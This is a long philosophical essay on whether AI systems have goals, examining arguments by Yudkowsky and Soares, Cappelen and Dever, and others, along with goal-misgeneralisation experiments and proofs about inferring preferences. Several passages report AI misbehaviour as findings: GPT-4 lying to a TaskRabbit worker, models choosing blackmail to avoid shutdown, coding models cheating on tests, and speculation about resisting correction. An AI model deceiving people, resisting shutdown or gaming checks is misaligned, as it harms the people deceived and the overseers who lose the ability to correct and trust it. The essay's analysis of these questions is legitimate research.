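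*Machine wanting* (2013) makes a more philosophical version of the complaint. It argues that wants are physical things or events, while logic deals in propositions, so pure logic cannot produce a want and no machine that runs on pure logic can have one. The argument does not rule out wants in other kinds of machine. The paper also proposes that all goal-directed systems share a certain nested physical structure, which an engineer would need to understand to simulate human motivation.

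Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accuse the blogger of "mechanomorphism", their term for the mistake of assuming that an AI must have the stereotypical limits of machines because it is made of mechanical parts. The charge doesn't quite fit, because the blogger never says that AI must be rigid or stupid. Their chess example in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* is a better reply. The best way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to ask which move would make it most likely to win, rather than to imagine a human opponent or a mindless automaton. This is still the best method even if every step of the program follows from its instructions.

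Commenters on the blog made a point like Shevlin's, asking whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. The remark about training is also weaker than it looks. Training may explain how an AI came to pursue something, but the AI is still the one pursuing it, just as falcons are the ones hunting even though natural selection explains how they came to hunt.

The blogger does have a fair complaint about the book. It first says that people can reason about AI as though it had desires, but later chapters treat a superintelligent AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest. This is consistent if "preferences" means only reliable steering, but the examples of the wasp and the thermostat don't support any stronger meaning that readers may take from the word.

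### Starting from "it answered my question"

Where Yudkowsky and Soares distrust a model's resemblance to people, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, treat ordinary conversation with it as the best place to begin. They ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it tells them that Paris is the capital. They take it as a plain observation that ChatGPT understood the question and answered it. From this they reach goals by a few short steps:

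1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, and speech acts are actions.
3. Anything that performs actions has intentions that guide them.
4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.
5. ChatGPT therefore has goals.

A parallel chain leads from reliable correct answers to knowledge and from knowledge to belief. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can believe, desire, plan and reason. Yet none of the links they list in setting out the argument ends in desire. They describe the argument as a scheme that others can extend with further links.

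Cappelen and Dever call the opposite procedure "The Reverse", which is to work out a theory of understanding first and then check whether language models fit it. They reply that biologists found frogs long before anybody knew about genes, and could not have developed a theory of frogs otherwise. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, people ask a few Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Linguists still disagree about the general form of a language's rules, so if people needed a theory before they could test her, nobody would know who speaks Mandarin.

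Cappelen and Dever argue against the view that people speak loosely about chatbots, as they do about household appliances. They say that loose speakers back down when challenged. A man who says that his refrigerator is angry with him will admit, if asked, that he only means the ice machine keeps turning off. If he says that ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London and a friend asks whether it really tells people things, he is likely to say yes and describe the directions. Speakers can also qualify loose talk with words like "roughly", as in "dinner will be ready in roughly an hour", but Cappelen and Dever say that this doesn't work for talk about language models.

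This is decent evidence that people mean what they say, but not that what they say is true, since villagers who called their neighbours witches would have stood by it too. Cappelen and Dever therefore add an argument that people are very good at detecting minds. People talk to one another and to their dogs, and hardly ever conclude that a pavement has beliefs. If pressed, Cappelen and Dever would put the success rate well above 99%. They don't think that ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, is a counterexample. In one well-known exchange, a company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person lost patience within four of ELIZA's sentences.

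People's record of recognising minds is less impressive than it sounds, because until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was human. A person could do very well just by recognising human beings. Cappelen and Dever consider this objection and reply that people also attribute minds to fictional creatures with quite different bodies. But a story's author decides whether its alien has a mind, so readers never have to work this out themselves. People's judgements about minds have been reliable for people, dogs and refrigerators, but nobody has an independent way of checking them for language models.

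### Do the links amount to a theory?

Some readers took Cappelen and Dever to be functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting inputs, outputs and other mental states. If functionalism is true, a system that behaves and is organised in the right way has a mind. Philosophers have invented many counterexamples, such as John Searle's story of a man who follows a rule book to produce correct answers in Chinese without understanding them.

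Cappelen and Dever deny that they need functionalism, because they offer evidence of mental states, not an account of what those states are. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, people reasonably conclude that he is the murderer. He could be innocent, but that possibility alone does not weaken the case against him. In the same way, Searle's story shows at most that the evidence from conversation could mislead. A sceptic has to name a feature that people have and the rule-follower lacks, show that nothing can have a mind without it, and show that language models lack it too.

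They treat the links between mental capacities the same way. Answering a question correctly is normally a sign of knowing the answer, and even someone who thinks a creature could in principle have a single mental state and no others can accept this. Teachers rely on it when they set exams. A person who agrees that Claude answered a question about Spain but denies that it knew the answer must explain why answering is a sign of knowledge in students but not in Claude.

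The links are general claims that people can use to decide new cases, which is much of what they want a theory for, but they are not a theory of what makes something a goal. They also rest on experience of a particular population. Someone who hears croaking by a pond can infer, without a theory of frogs, that something there eats flies. If the croaking might come from a loudspeaker, she can't safely infer this until she knows something about what connects croaking with eating flies. Similarly, the link from action to intention has been reliable among people and other animals, but whether it holds for a language model depends on what connects action with intention in people, which is a theoretical question.

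Cappelen and Dever partly accept this. They say that assessing the links brings back familiar philosophical theorising, and insist only that it should not come first. They also note that an opponent can reason in the opposite direction, since someone who is sure that ChatGPT has no goals can accept every link and conclude that it never really answered the question. The links are compatible with reasoning in either direction, so the choice depends on how much confidence the original observation deserves.

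The goals in this argument are also rather small. According to the argument, when ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France, it intends to say so and has the goal of carrying out that intention. It doesn't follow that the goal lasts beyond the conversation or has any weight against other priorities, as a value would.

### Everyday practice as a starting point

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a weaker position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They concede that everyone who thinks language models have minds may be mistaken, so their number proves little. But they argue that the habit of attributing mental states is a reasonable response to a problem we also face with other people, whose minds we can't observe directly. They quote Stevan Harnad's example of someone who has exchanged letters with a pen pal for a lifetime. She would not need to see him to infer that he had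 a mind, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw the inference just because he turned out to be a machine.

They conclude that everyday practice gives a reason, which further evidence can overturn, to attribute undemanding states such as knowledge, beliefs and desires. They advise more caution about conscious experience. Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness aside, but claim that ChatGPT is an agent on a par with humans. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that some attributions are sometimes justified, much as people attribute beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs are just like their own.

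Failure on similar tasks might overturn an attribution. A tutor who thinks a student has learned arithmetic will reconsider if the student does no better than chance on another teacher's test. Critics make the same point about language models, which sometimes solve a problem and then fail when the wording changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures can count against an attribution, but only if a lack of ability best explains them. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make systematic mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

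These replies work better for abilities than for wants. A student who knows arithmetic can still fail a test because he is tired. But on a behavioural definition, wanting an outcome means reaching it despite obstacles, so a system that is regularly stopped by a small obstacle wants the outcome less.

Whether desires count as "undemanding" also depends on the theory of desire. They are undemanding if they are dispositions to act, but quite demanding if they require a capacity for pleasure, as the hedonic theory holds. Everyday practice doesn't settle which account is right. Grzankowski and colleagues mention philosophers who would support their choice, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, but a hedonic theorist could accept their whole method and still refuse to attribute desires to a chatbot.

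### Silent engines and fluent chatbots

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use examples of systems that don't talk, and say these examples show how a system will behave when something gets in its way. Cappelen and Dever use a system whose behaviour is almost all conversation, and say its conversations are strong evidence of a mind much like a person's. Grzankowski and colleagues start from the same conversations and draw a provisional conclusion about a few kinds of mental state.

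The choice of examples affects which systems count as having goals. On the behavioural definition, a chess engine wants something within its game. Cappelen and Dever's method doesn't obviously give that result, because the engine answers no questions. A player might say that the engine wants to trade queens, but might also take the remark back when challenged. If a chatbot answered questions well but gave up at the first difficulty, Cappelen and Dever would credit it with goals, while Yudkowsky and Soares would see little sign that it wants anything.

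The approaches sometimes agree. Among their examples of how people ordinarily talk, Cappelen and Dever include a report that GPT-4 "tricked" a worker on the site TaskRabbit. GPT-4 had asked the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep programs out of websites, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Cappelen and Dever rely on literal descriptions like "tricked". Yudkowsky and Soares look for behaviour such as getting round an obstacle, which GPT-4 also did. If in another trial it had admitted to being a robot and stopped there, that would count heavily against its wanting to get past the puzzle in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Cappelen and Dever could still say that it had understood the worker's question, answered it, and had a goal in doing so.

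## Do the examples prove too little or assume too much?

Most people who ask whether an AI has goals want to know something further, such as whether it will let its operators switch it off, what it will do in a situation nobody has tried, or whether anyone can wrong it. Clear cases help them only if sharing a word with those cases tells them something about these matters. The paradigm-case dilemma is an argument that examples alone cannot do this:

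1. Anyone who explains "goal" by clear cases either counts simple systems such as chess engines among them or counts only people and animals.
2. If chess engines are clear cases, many AI systems have goals, but little follows about shutdown, new situations or moral standing.
3. If only people and animals are clear cases, a good deal follows from having a goal. But an AI differs from people and animals in many ways, and the cases do not say which differences matter.
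4. Until somebody gives a theoretical account that says which differences matter, it is not settled whether "goal" applies to an AI.
5. Examples alone therefore either support an attribution too weak to answer the further questions or fail to support one at all.

Listing both kinds of case together doesn't avoid the choice. If "goal" covers both the engine and the dog, having a goal guarantees only what they have in common. The engine does nothing to avoid being switched off, so having a goal doesn't guarantee that a system will try to avoid it.

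Examples drawn only from people and animals don't show which differences to ignore when deciding whether an AI system has goals or values. A dog that wants to go out will scratch at the door, come back to it after its owner calls it away, and whine if nobody comes. A language-model agent may similarly keep looking for a way to finish a report after several attempts have failed. But the agent got its target from a sentence somebody typed, may remember nothing tomorrow, and may feel nothing. Someone worried about the agent's welfare may care about little besides whether it feels anything, which may not matter to someone worried about shutdown.

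### A challenge over the chess engine

In a 2023 post on long tasks, Soares argued that AI's weakness at them and its lack of want-like behaviour were more or less the same fact. Long real-world tasks run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that finishes one has to keep returning to its target, which is roughly what he meant by wanting. He borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody says a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

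Soares granted that chess programs already show some of this behaviour. The commenter who talked about flipping over the board replied that if a chess program does want to win, then it hardly matters whether an AI wants things, because we can't infer anything from the program's wanting about what it would do in the real world. If the program doesn't want to win, then a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything, and the connection Soares drew between planning and wanting fails.

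Premise 2 of the dilemma is the complaint that we learn nothing from the engine's wanting to win. The commenter preferred to say that the engine wants nothing, and he used this as a counterexample to Soares rather than as a point about people and animals. But this view leads to the same difficulty, since someone who denies that the engine wants to win ought to be able to say what it lacks.

Another participant argued that an engine's training limits what it can know and what goals it can develop, so it aims to win only within the game. By contrast, they said, a general model trained on everything people have recorded, and put under extreme pressure never to lose at chess, might find strategies outside the game. The critic doubted this and expected an ordinary general model that was also very good at chess. The participant then conceded that the example was badly chosen, because the surest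 way never to lose at chess is to refuse to play. Someone else recalled a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing.

The suggestion about limits may well be right, but it is the beginning of a theory rather than an example. It is a general claim that what a system can come to pursue depends on what it can perceive and affect, and on what training rewards. This claim became necessary as soon as the engine and the general model seemed to differ.

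Soares, Yudkowsky and four co-authors made a similar argument in *The Problem*, a 2025 statement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They offer the chess engine Stockfish as a system with a clear goal. No opponent can get it to go easy, it changes its plans at once when someone interferes with them, and it looks ahead for trouble. *The Problem* then argues that a highly capable, goal-oriented AI would treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles, much as it would treat a wall. Yet Stockfish, which is as relentless as anything in its own domain, does nothing when a user closes the program. MIRI could explain this by saying that Stockfish's goal concerns only positions on the board and that the engine knows nothing about the computer it runs on. That is a good explanation, but it means the prediction about shutdown depends on the future AI's wider knowledge and goals,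 not on its resemblance to Stockfish.

### Changing the prompt

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was the commenter who objected that a new prompt changes what a model wants, while arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can neither control nor test for. He thought Soares's argument used "want" in different senses. As he described it, Soares first treats any system that completes a long task as having wanted, by definition, to complete it, and then claims that an AI that wants something will undermine its tests and safety measures. That prediction is plausible only if "want" means much more than the definition requires.

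One defender of Soares answered that the post's title was only about long-task ability correlating with wanting, not about hidden or uncontrollable wanting. He thought it would be clearer to establish that such systems want things and then argue separately about whether people can see and control what they want. This is sensible, but it grants Christiano's point that wanting in a thin sense does not imply the dangerous features.

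The thread also covered why long tasks might require wanting at all. Soares's supporters argued that reality is too complicated for anyone to plan everything in advance. Even in chess, a program couldn't list all its moves before the game, because the opponent has too many possible replies. A system that only gives advice must therefore be told about each surprise and revise its advice. Christiano's side asked why people couldn't simply consult it again at every step.

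One participant imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person reviewed its actions an hour at a time and rated how well they seemed to serve the project. The AI might come to aim for good ratings without caring how the project turned out, and the project might still get done. He thought something similar was common in companies. Another commenter replied that companies contain plenty of wanting, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Both points seem right, and together they show that completing a long task need not involve wanting anything that far ahead.

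Soares further claimed that the target a capable AI steers towards may be neither the one it was trained on nor the one its user asks for. If so, changing the prompt would not give people control, which would answer Christiano. His evidence was that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception. One commenter doubted that observers would ever have thought humans were trying to maximise their descendants, since an Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BC contains contraceptive recipes. Soares said he had given even less argument for this further claim than for his first. The further claim is the one that matters for risk, and clear cases of wanting do not support it.

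### Diagnostic dilution

The 2025 post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* describes the same kind of shift as a mistake about probability. Someone replaces a specific fact they know with a vaguer one that it implies, then draws a conclusion that only the vaguer fact supports. In the post's example, a person about to meet a stranger wonders how many children the stranger has. The person forgets that the answer is a number of children and treats it only as a whole number that fits into 32 bits of computer memory. Nearly all such numbers are greater than a million, so the person concludes that the stranger probably has more than a million children.

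In the argument about AI, let X be the fact that a system completes long tasks, Y the fact that it is goal-directed, and A the outcome that it resists correction. Suppose that X implies Y. Then someone who knows X should ask how likely A is given X, and the likelihood of A given Y may be very different. Imagine 100 goal-directed systems, of which 5 complete long tasks. None of those 5 resists correction, but 90 of the other 95 do. Then:

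- P(X given Y) = 5/100 = 0.05
- P(A given Y) = 90/100 = 0.9
- P(A given X) = 0/5 = 0

A commenter worked out how far the two likelihoods can come apart. Systems that complete long tasks and accept correction are a subset of the goal-directed systems that accept correction, so they cannot outnumber them. It follows that

P(X given Y) ≤ P(not A given Y) / P(not A given X).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.1 divided by 1, so systems that complete long tasks could make up at most 10% of goal-directed systems. If they made up half, at least 80% of them would have to resist correction. The commenter gave the example of a caller who reports a tiger in the back yard to a department that sends people out to deal with "a feline". The people sent arrive unprepared only because so few of the felines they meet are tigers.

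The commenter then argued that systems that complete long tasks are the "canonical example" of systems that act strategically, so they are unlikely to be a tiny share of such systems. The post's writer replied that the claim about goal-directed systems in general covers every such agent one might imagine, and that the behaviours that complete any particular long task are a tiny share of those. The commenter had meant systems that complete long tasks of any kind, which is a much larger group. Neither could settle this by counting, because there is no agreed population of possible AI systems to sample from. Being a canonical example also doesn't show how common a kind of system is, just as a robin being a very clear case of a bird doesn't show what share of birds are robins.

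Some readers objected to the example about children because numbers that fit into 32 bits aren't necessarily all equally likely. One reader, thinking of the numbers that programs actually store, expected many zeros. This makes it a less natural mistake to conclude that a stranger has a million children. The objection doesn't affect the example of the 100 systems, which makes no such assumption.

### The stadium builder

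The claim about goal-directed systems in general comes from the idea of instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes how this idea is used in leading arguments about AI risk to conclude that AI systems will seek power, because power is valuable to agents with many different goals. Accounts of resistance to shutdown rely on much the same idea, since an AI can usually do more for its goal if it is still running.

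*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* uses an imagined AI that builds football stadiums to show where this goes wrong. Thinking through the job shows that the AI must cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate over planning, and prefer a finished stadium to an amazing statue out front, but not that it must eliminate everyone who might threaten it. People reach that last conclusion by setting aside the details of the job and reasoning about goal-directed agents in general.

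One critic answered that a builder does face opponents, such as hostile regulators, squatters and dishonest contractors, so it needs a way to deal with threats. He added that people already know how to build stadiums and check the result, but that for a task beyond human ability, developers could not divide the work into parts they understand or say in advance which threats the AI should deal with. The writer thought that even eliminating disease would consist mostly of recognisable science, negotiation and office politics. That seems too quick, because the critic worried about whether anybody could check the work, and people who couldn't follow an unfamiliar scientific method might mistake it for ordinary science.

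Another critic pointed out that a stadium is eventually finished, but an AI running one to maximise income would never be done, and taking over more of the economy would always help. The writer objected that this describes a goal the AI has, when the argument was supposed to start from a task it completes. The objection is logically correct, but a company could easily give an AI the open-ended task of increasing its income, so the example at least describes a kind of system for which the conclusion is more plausible.

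The writer also proposed two premises that would repair MIRI's argument. The first is that an AI that has to work while under attack might need to remove threats, though it could fight off hackers and still obey its legitimate operators. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI with some marks of goal-directedness might pick up the rest as it learned. The evidence for this was mixed in 2025. Models told to pursue their goal above all else often chose blackmail when the alternative was being shut off. Coding models sometimes cheated on the tests meant to check their programs, which looks like wanting to pass them. But the writer, who had used these models a great deal, had never seen one try to talk a user into an easier specification, which would also have helped it pass.

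The argument about probabilities leaves open whether systems that complete long tasks will accept correction. It shows that a conclusion about such systems needs a premise about them in particular, and that calling them goal-directed does not provide one.

### Accepting the thin sense

A defender of examples can agree that little follows from a thin goal but deny that this is a defect. On this view, examples establish that a system reaches some outcome despite obstacles, and any further conclusion needs more evidence. Similarly, doctors consider a fever important even though a thermometer doesn't show what caused it.

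Each conclusion would need different further evidence. An AI has a reason to resist shutdown only if its target extends past that point, it can prevent the shutdown, and doing so would serve the target better than giving way. An agent told to finish a report by five o'clock has no such reason at six. To predict what an AI will do in a new situation, someone has to vary the conditions and see which outcome it keeps reaching. Moral standing may depend on whether the AI feels anything or endorses what it pursues. But one could also argue, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do for language agents, that undemanding desires are enough to give a system welfare.

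The examples are still useful even if the extra evidence supports the conclusions by itself, because the thin attribution helps people decide what to test. If an agent has found its way round every obstacle so far, an obvious next test is to have an operator try to stop it. Without the attribution, a tester would have little reason to try that before countless other things.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that behavioural success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well when doing so is useful to it. An agent that lets a tester stop it may have no objection to being stopped, or may have recognised the test. The thin-sense approach is sound, but it depends on evidence that is hardest to get from the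 systems people worry about most.

### Long tasks since 2023

Soares tied weak wanting to weakness at long tasks, which AI has since become much better at. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by a "time horizon". The 50% horizon is the time people need for software tasks that an AI has an even chance of completing (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR's figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. By then, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

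METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the change is too large for the new tasks to explain much of it. Equal multiples of human time are also not equal gains. Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the progress since GPT-5 has been above that range.

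The models are weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked some of them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A defender of Soares could say that a week of checkable software work does not fully test his claim, which was about a large and surprising world. That is a reasonable defence, provided the defender says which tasks would fully test the claim.

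The claim can be read in two ways. If wanting simply means finishing long tasks despite obstacles, then today's models want things more than those of 2023 did, and no further observation could show otherwise. Soares himself called the point almost tautological. If the claim is instead that being good at long tasks makes a model more tenacious in general, it predicts that models will keep to a target under pressures unrelated to the task.

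*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which tested whether agents keep to a goal over time, gives some support to this prediction. Recent agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund strongly resisted pressure to abandon that goal, although the paper also argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. But the researchers had assigned the goal, so the result fits equally well with Christiano's picture of wants that come from the prompt. The paper also raises the concern that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, but does not present this as a finding.

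It is also unclear which system has the tenacity. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from whether information lasts between sessions. The software around a model can keep a long task going within a short context by summarising as it goes. The model and software together may then stay on course for a week, although the model handles only a small part of the task at a time. This success is evidence that the combined system has a thin goal, but weaker evidence that the model has one that lasts a week.

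Few people in the thread made forecasts that anyone could check. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded raters preferred at least half the time to novels picked at random from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Other participants replied that nobody had said how to measure whether an AI is tool-like, and that this was most of what they disagreed about. One thought it would take many scientific insights to make predictions about it precise. Without some account of what separates a tool from an agent, nobody could judge whether the second forecast was right.

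Christiano asked the other side to forecast a task that AI could not do until it had wants. A supporter of Soares suggested training a model only on data up to 1990 and seeing whether it would invent later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares had proposed this test in another discussion, and had himself noted that it only tangentially tested the relevant ability. Progress on long tasks does not by itself decide between Soares and Christiano. Christiano also expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he connected this with earning high reward in a wide variety of situations rather than with the length of the task.

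Resistance to correction would be stronger evidence. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a post about whether AI systems will accept correction, observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to meet the stated conditions for resistance. He asked whether anyone would predict that it would try to hack into Anthropic to prevent its own retirement. This was a fair challenge to the view that models start to resist correction as soon as they are moderately capable. But it concerned a 2025 model, and gives little reassurance about successors that can work for far longer.

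### The premise about theory

Premise 2 still stands. Everyone in these exchanges who argued from a chess engine's kind of goal to resistance to shutdown added a claim about what the AI knows, what it can affect or how training shaped it. People who accept the thin sense agree, and reply only that a weak attribution can still be worth making. Premises 1 and 3 also stand, because a mixed list of examples guarantees no more than its simplest example does, and we can't learn from the example of a dog which of its differences from a language model matter.

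Premise 4 is less secure. It assumes that until somebody has a theory, it is not settled whether "goal" applies to an AI. But samples may be able to fix what a word names before anyone has a theory of the thing, as samples of water did long before chemists knew what water was made of. If "goal" works like "water", there may already be a correct answer to whether a given AI has goals, even though nobody knows it yet.

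## Can behaviour single out one goal?

Even if an AI has goals, anyone who wants to predict it must still find out what they are. Any behaviour fits more than one goal, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. This is true even of a chess engine, although everybody who watches one names the same goal. Some of the rival goals are silly, but others are so reasonable that researchers have trained a system for one goal and found it pursuing another.

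### A goal for every policy

One proof of this needs no experiment. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 post on the AI Alignment Forum, starts from a policy that specifies what an agent would do after every possible history, meaning everything that has happened so far. He then defines a utility function, which is a rule for scoring what happens:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

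A machine that presses button A on odd-numbered steps and button B on even-numbered ones maximises a function U that gives one point for each step that fits this pattern. Over ten steps it scores 10, and a machine that does anything else scores at most 9. The same method works for every policy, because U can be defined to reward whatever the policy does. (If a run can end early, U must stay at 0 after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise an agent might depart from it once to prolong the run and collect more points later.) Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, applies the method to a creature that just twitches on the ground and finds that it also maximises something.

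Shah was answering the argument that a very intelligent agent must be goal-directed because its preferences would be consistent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps he has his apple back and is three pence poorer. A very intelligent agent would avoid such losses, and theorems show that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah replied that the theorems cannot show that the agent is goal-directed, since every policy maximises some utility function over whole histories. Preferences about whole histories are not unusual. As Grace remarks, an airline might boast of having pumped a customer for money, but the customer isn't worried because she paid to go somewhere and come back.

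One can object that training would weed out the stranger preferences. Developers usually score a system on later outcomes, and a system that runs in circles will score badly. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to pursue outcomes, but it relies on a premise about training that nobody could infer from the behaviour alone.

No one seriously thinks the twitching creature's goal is to twitch exactly as it does. The natural way to exclude such goals is to require that a goal be about the state of the world rather than the agent's own movements. That seems reasonable, but it still leaves many goals that fit the same behaviour.

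### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left of each level and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

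Because the coin is always at the right-hand end of each training level, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which goal an agent would learn. They trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, until it reached the coin reliably, and then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for something other than what it was rewarded for.

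Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", but it did not leave "go right" as the only candidate. In training the coin had also lain next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The network also included a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates, unlike the agent's moves, suggested that the wall was the goal. They were highest just in front of the wall and hardly changed when the coin was visible.

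An agent that runs to the right will also pick up some coins by accident, which makes its indifference to them hard to measure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped collected it in 55.50%. The difference could mean that the coin attracted the agent slightly, or only that the agent was better at staying alive. The clearest evidence of indifference is a level in which the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

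More varied training helps, but how much variety is needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much less likely to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. In a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

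They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Someone who had watched only the training could not have told whether the agent was pursuing the colour or the shape, just as Wittgenstein's child cannot tell whether "red" means the colour of the pillar box or its shape.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their algorithm compared the scenes that had earned a reward in training with scenes from 50 levels where the coins were scattered. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a picture typical of each and chose the coin. After more training on that reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. A cautious version, which used no human choice and aimed at the average of the two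 candidates, collected 65.42%. The method is useful for making an agent pursue what its developers intend. But the training data fitted both candidates, and a person had to choose between them. That choice also expressed what people wanted from the agent, so it would not help an observer discover what goal a finished agent has.

### A player who longs to lose

In CoinRun, a new situation could always separate the candidate goals that somebody had thought of. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some rival goals fit a person's behaviour in every situation. They studied machines that infer what people want by watching them. Since people are not perfectly rational, such a machine has to infer both a reward function R, which scores each option to represent what the person wants, and a planner p, the process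 that turns R into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, written p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assumed that the machine already has the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the person will do.

Imagine a man in front of a drinks machine with two buttons, who always presses the one for tea. At least three accounts of him fit:

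| Account of the man | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | He presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He prefers tea and chooses well | 1 | −1 | Pick the higher reward | Tea |
| He prefers coffee and always chooses badly | −1 | 1 | Pick the lower reward | Tea |
| He has no preference | 0 | 0 | Press tea regardless | Tea |

Swapping the buttons round will not separate the first two accounts, and neither will adding more drinks. If he takes cocoa when it is available, the first account gives cocoa a higher reward than tea and the second gives it a lower one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows at once that

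−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

The reversed planner with the reversed reward therefore produces the original policy. The third account also generalises, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Without some assumption about the planner, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

People usually deal with silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so the account on which the man prefers coffee is about as simple as the one on which he prefers tea. The account on which he has no preference is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the policy.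 They also argue, less formally, that the account most people would accept of a real person is more complex than these, because it has to include all the person's biases. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest program. But it would have to be a peculiar language, because in any language that can express a minus sign briefly, we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

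By the same reasoning, Stockfish's moves are consistent with it wanting to lose at chess and being completely incompetent at losing. People rightly reject this explanation, but the moves alone don't rule it out. People also assume that a system that chooses so consistently is choosing what it favours. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions", and point out that people must share many of them, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. These assumptions matter when someone acts on a belief about what another person wants. For example, a helpful robot that believed the second account of the man at the drinks machine would bring him coffee.

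The proof does not show that these assumptions are arbitrary. It is very safe to assume that Stockfish is competent, but less safe to assume this of a system that is good at some things and bad at others. When a language model leaves a task half done, it may have been unable to finish or may have had a different goal, and the observer needs some idea of what the model can do before deciding which.

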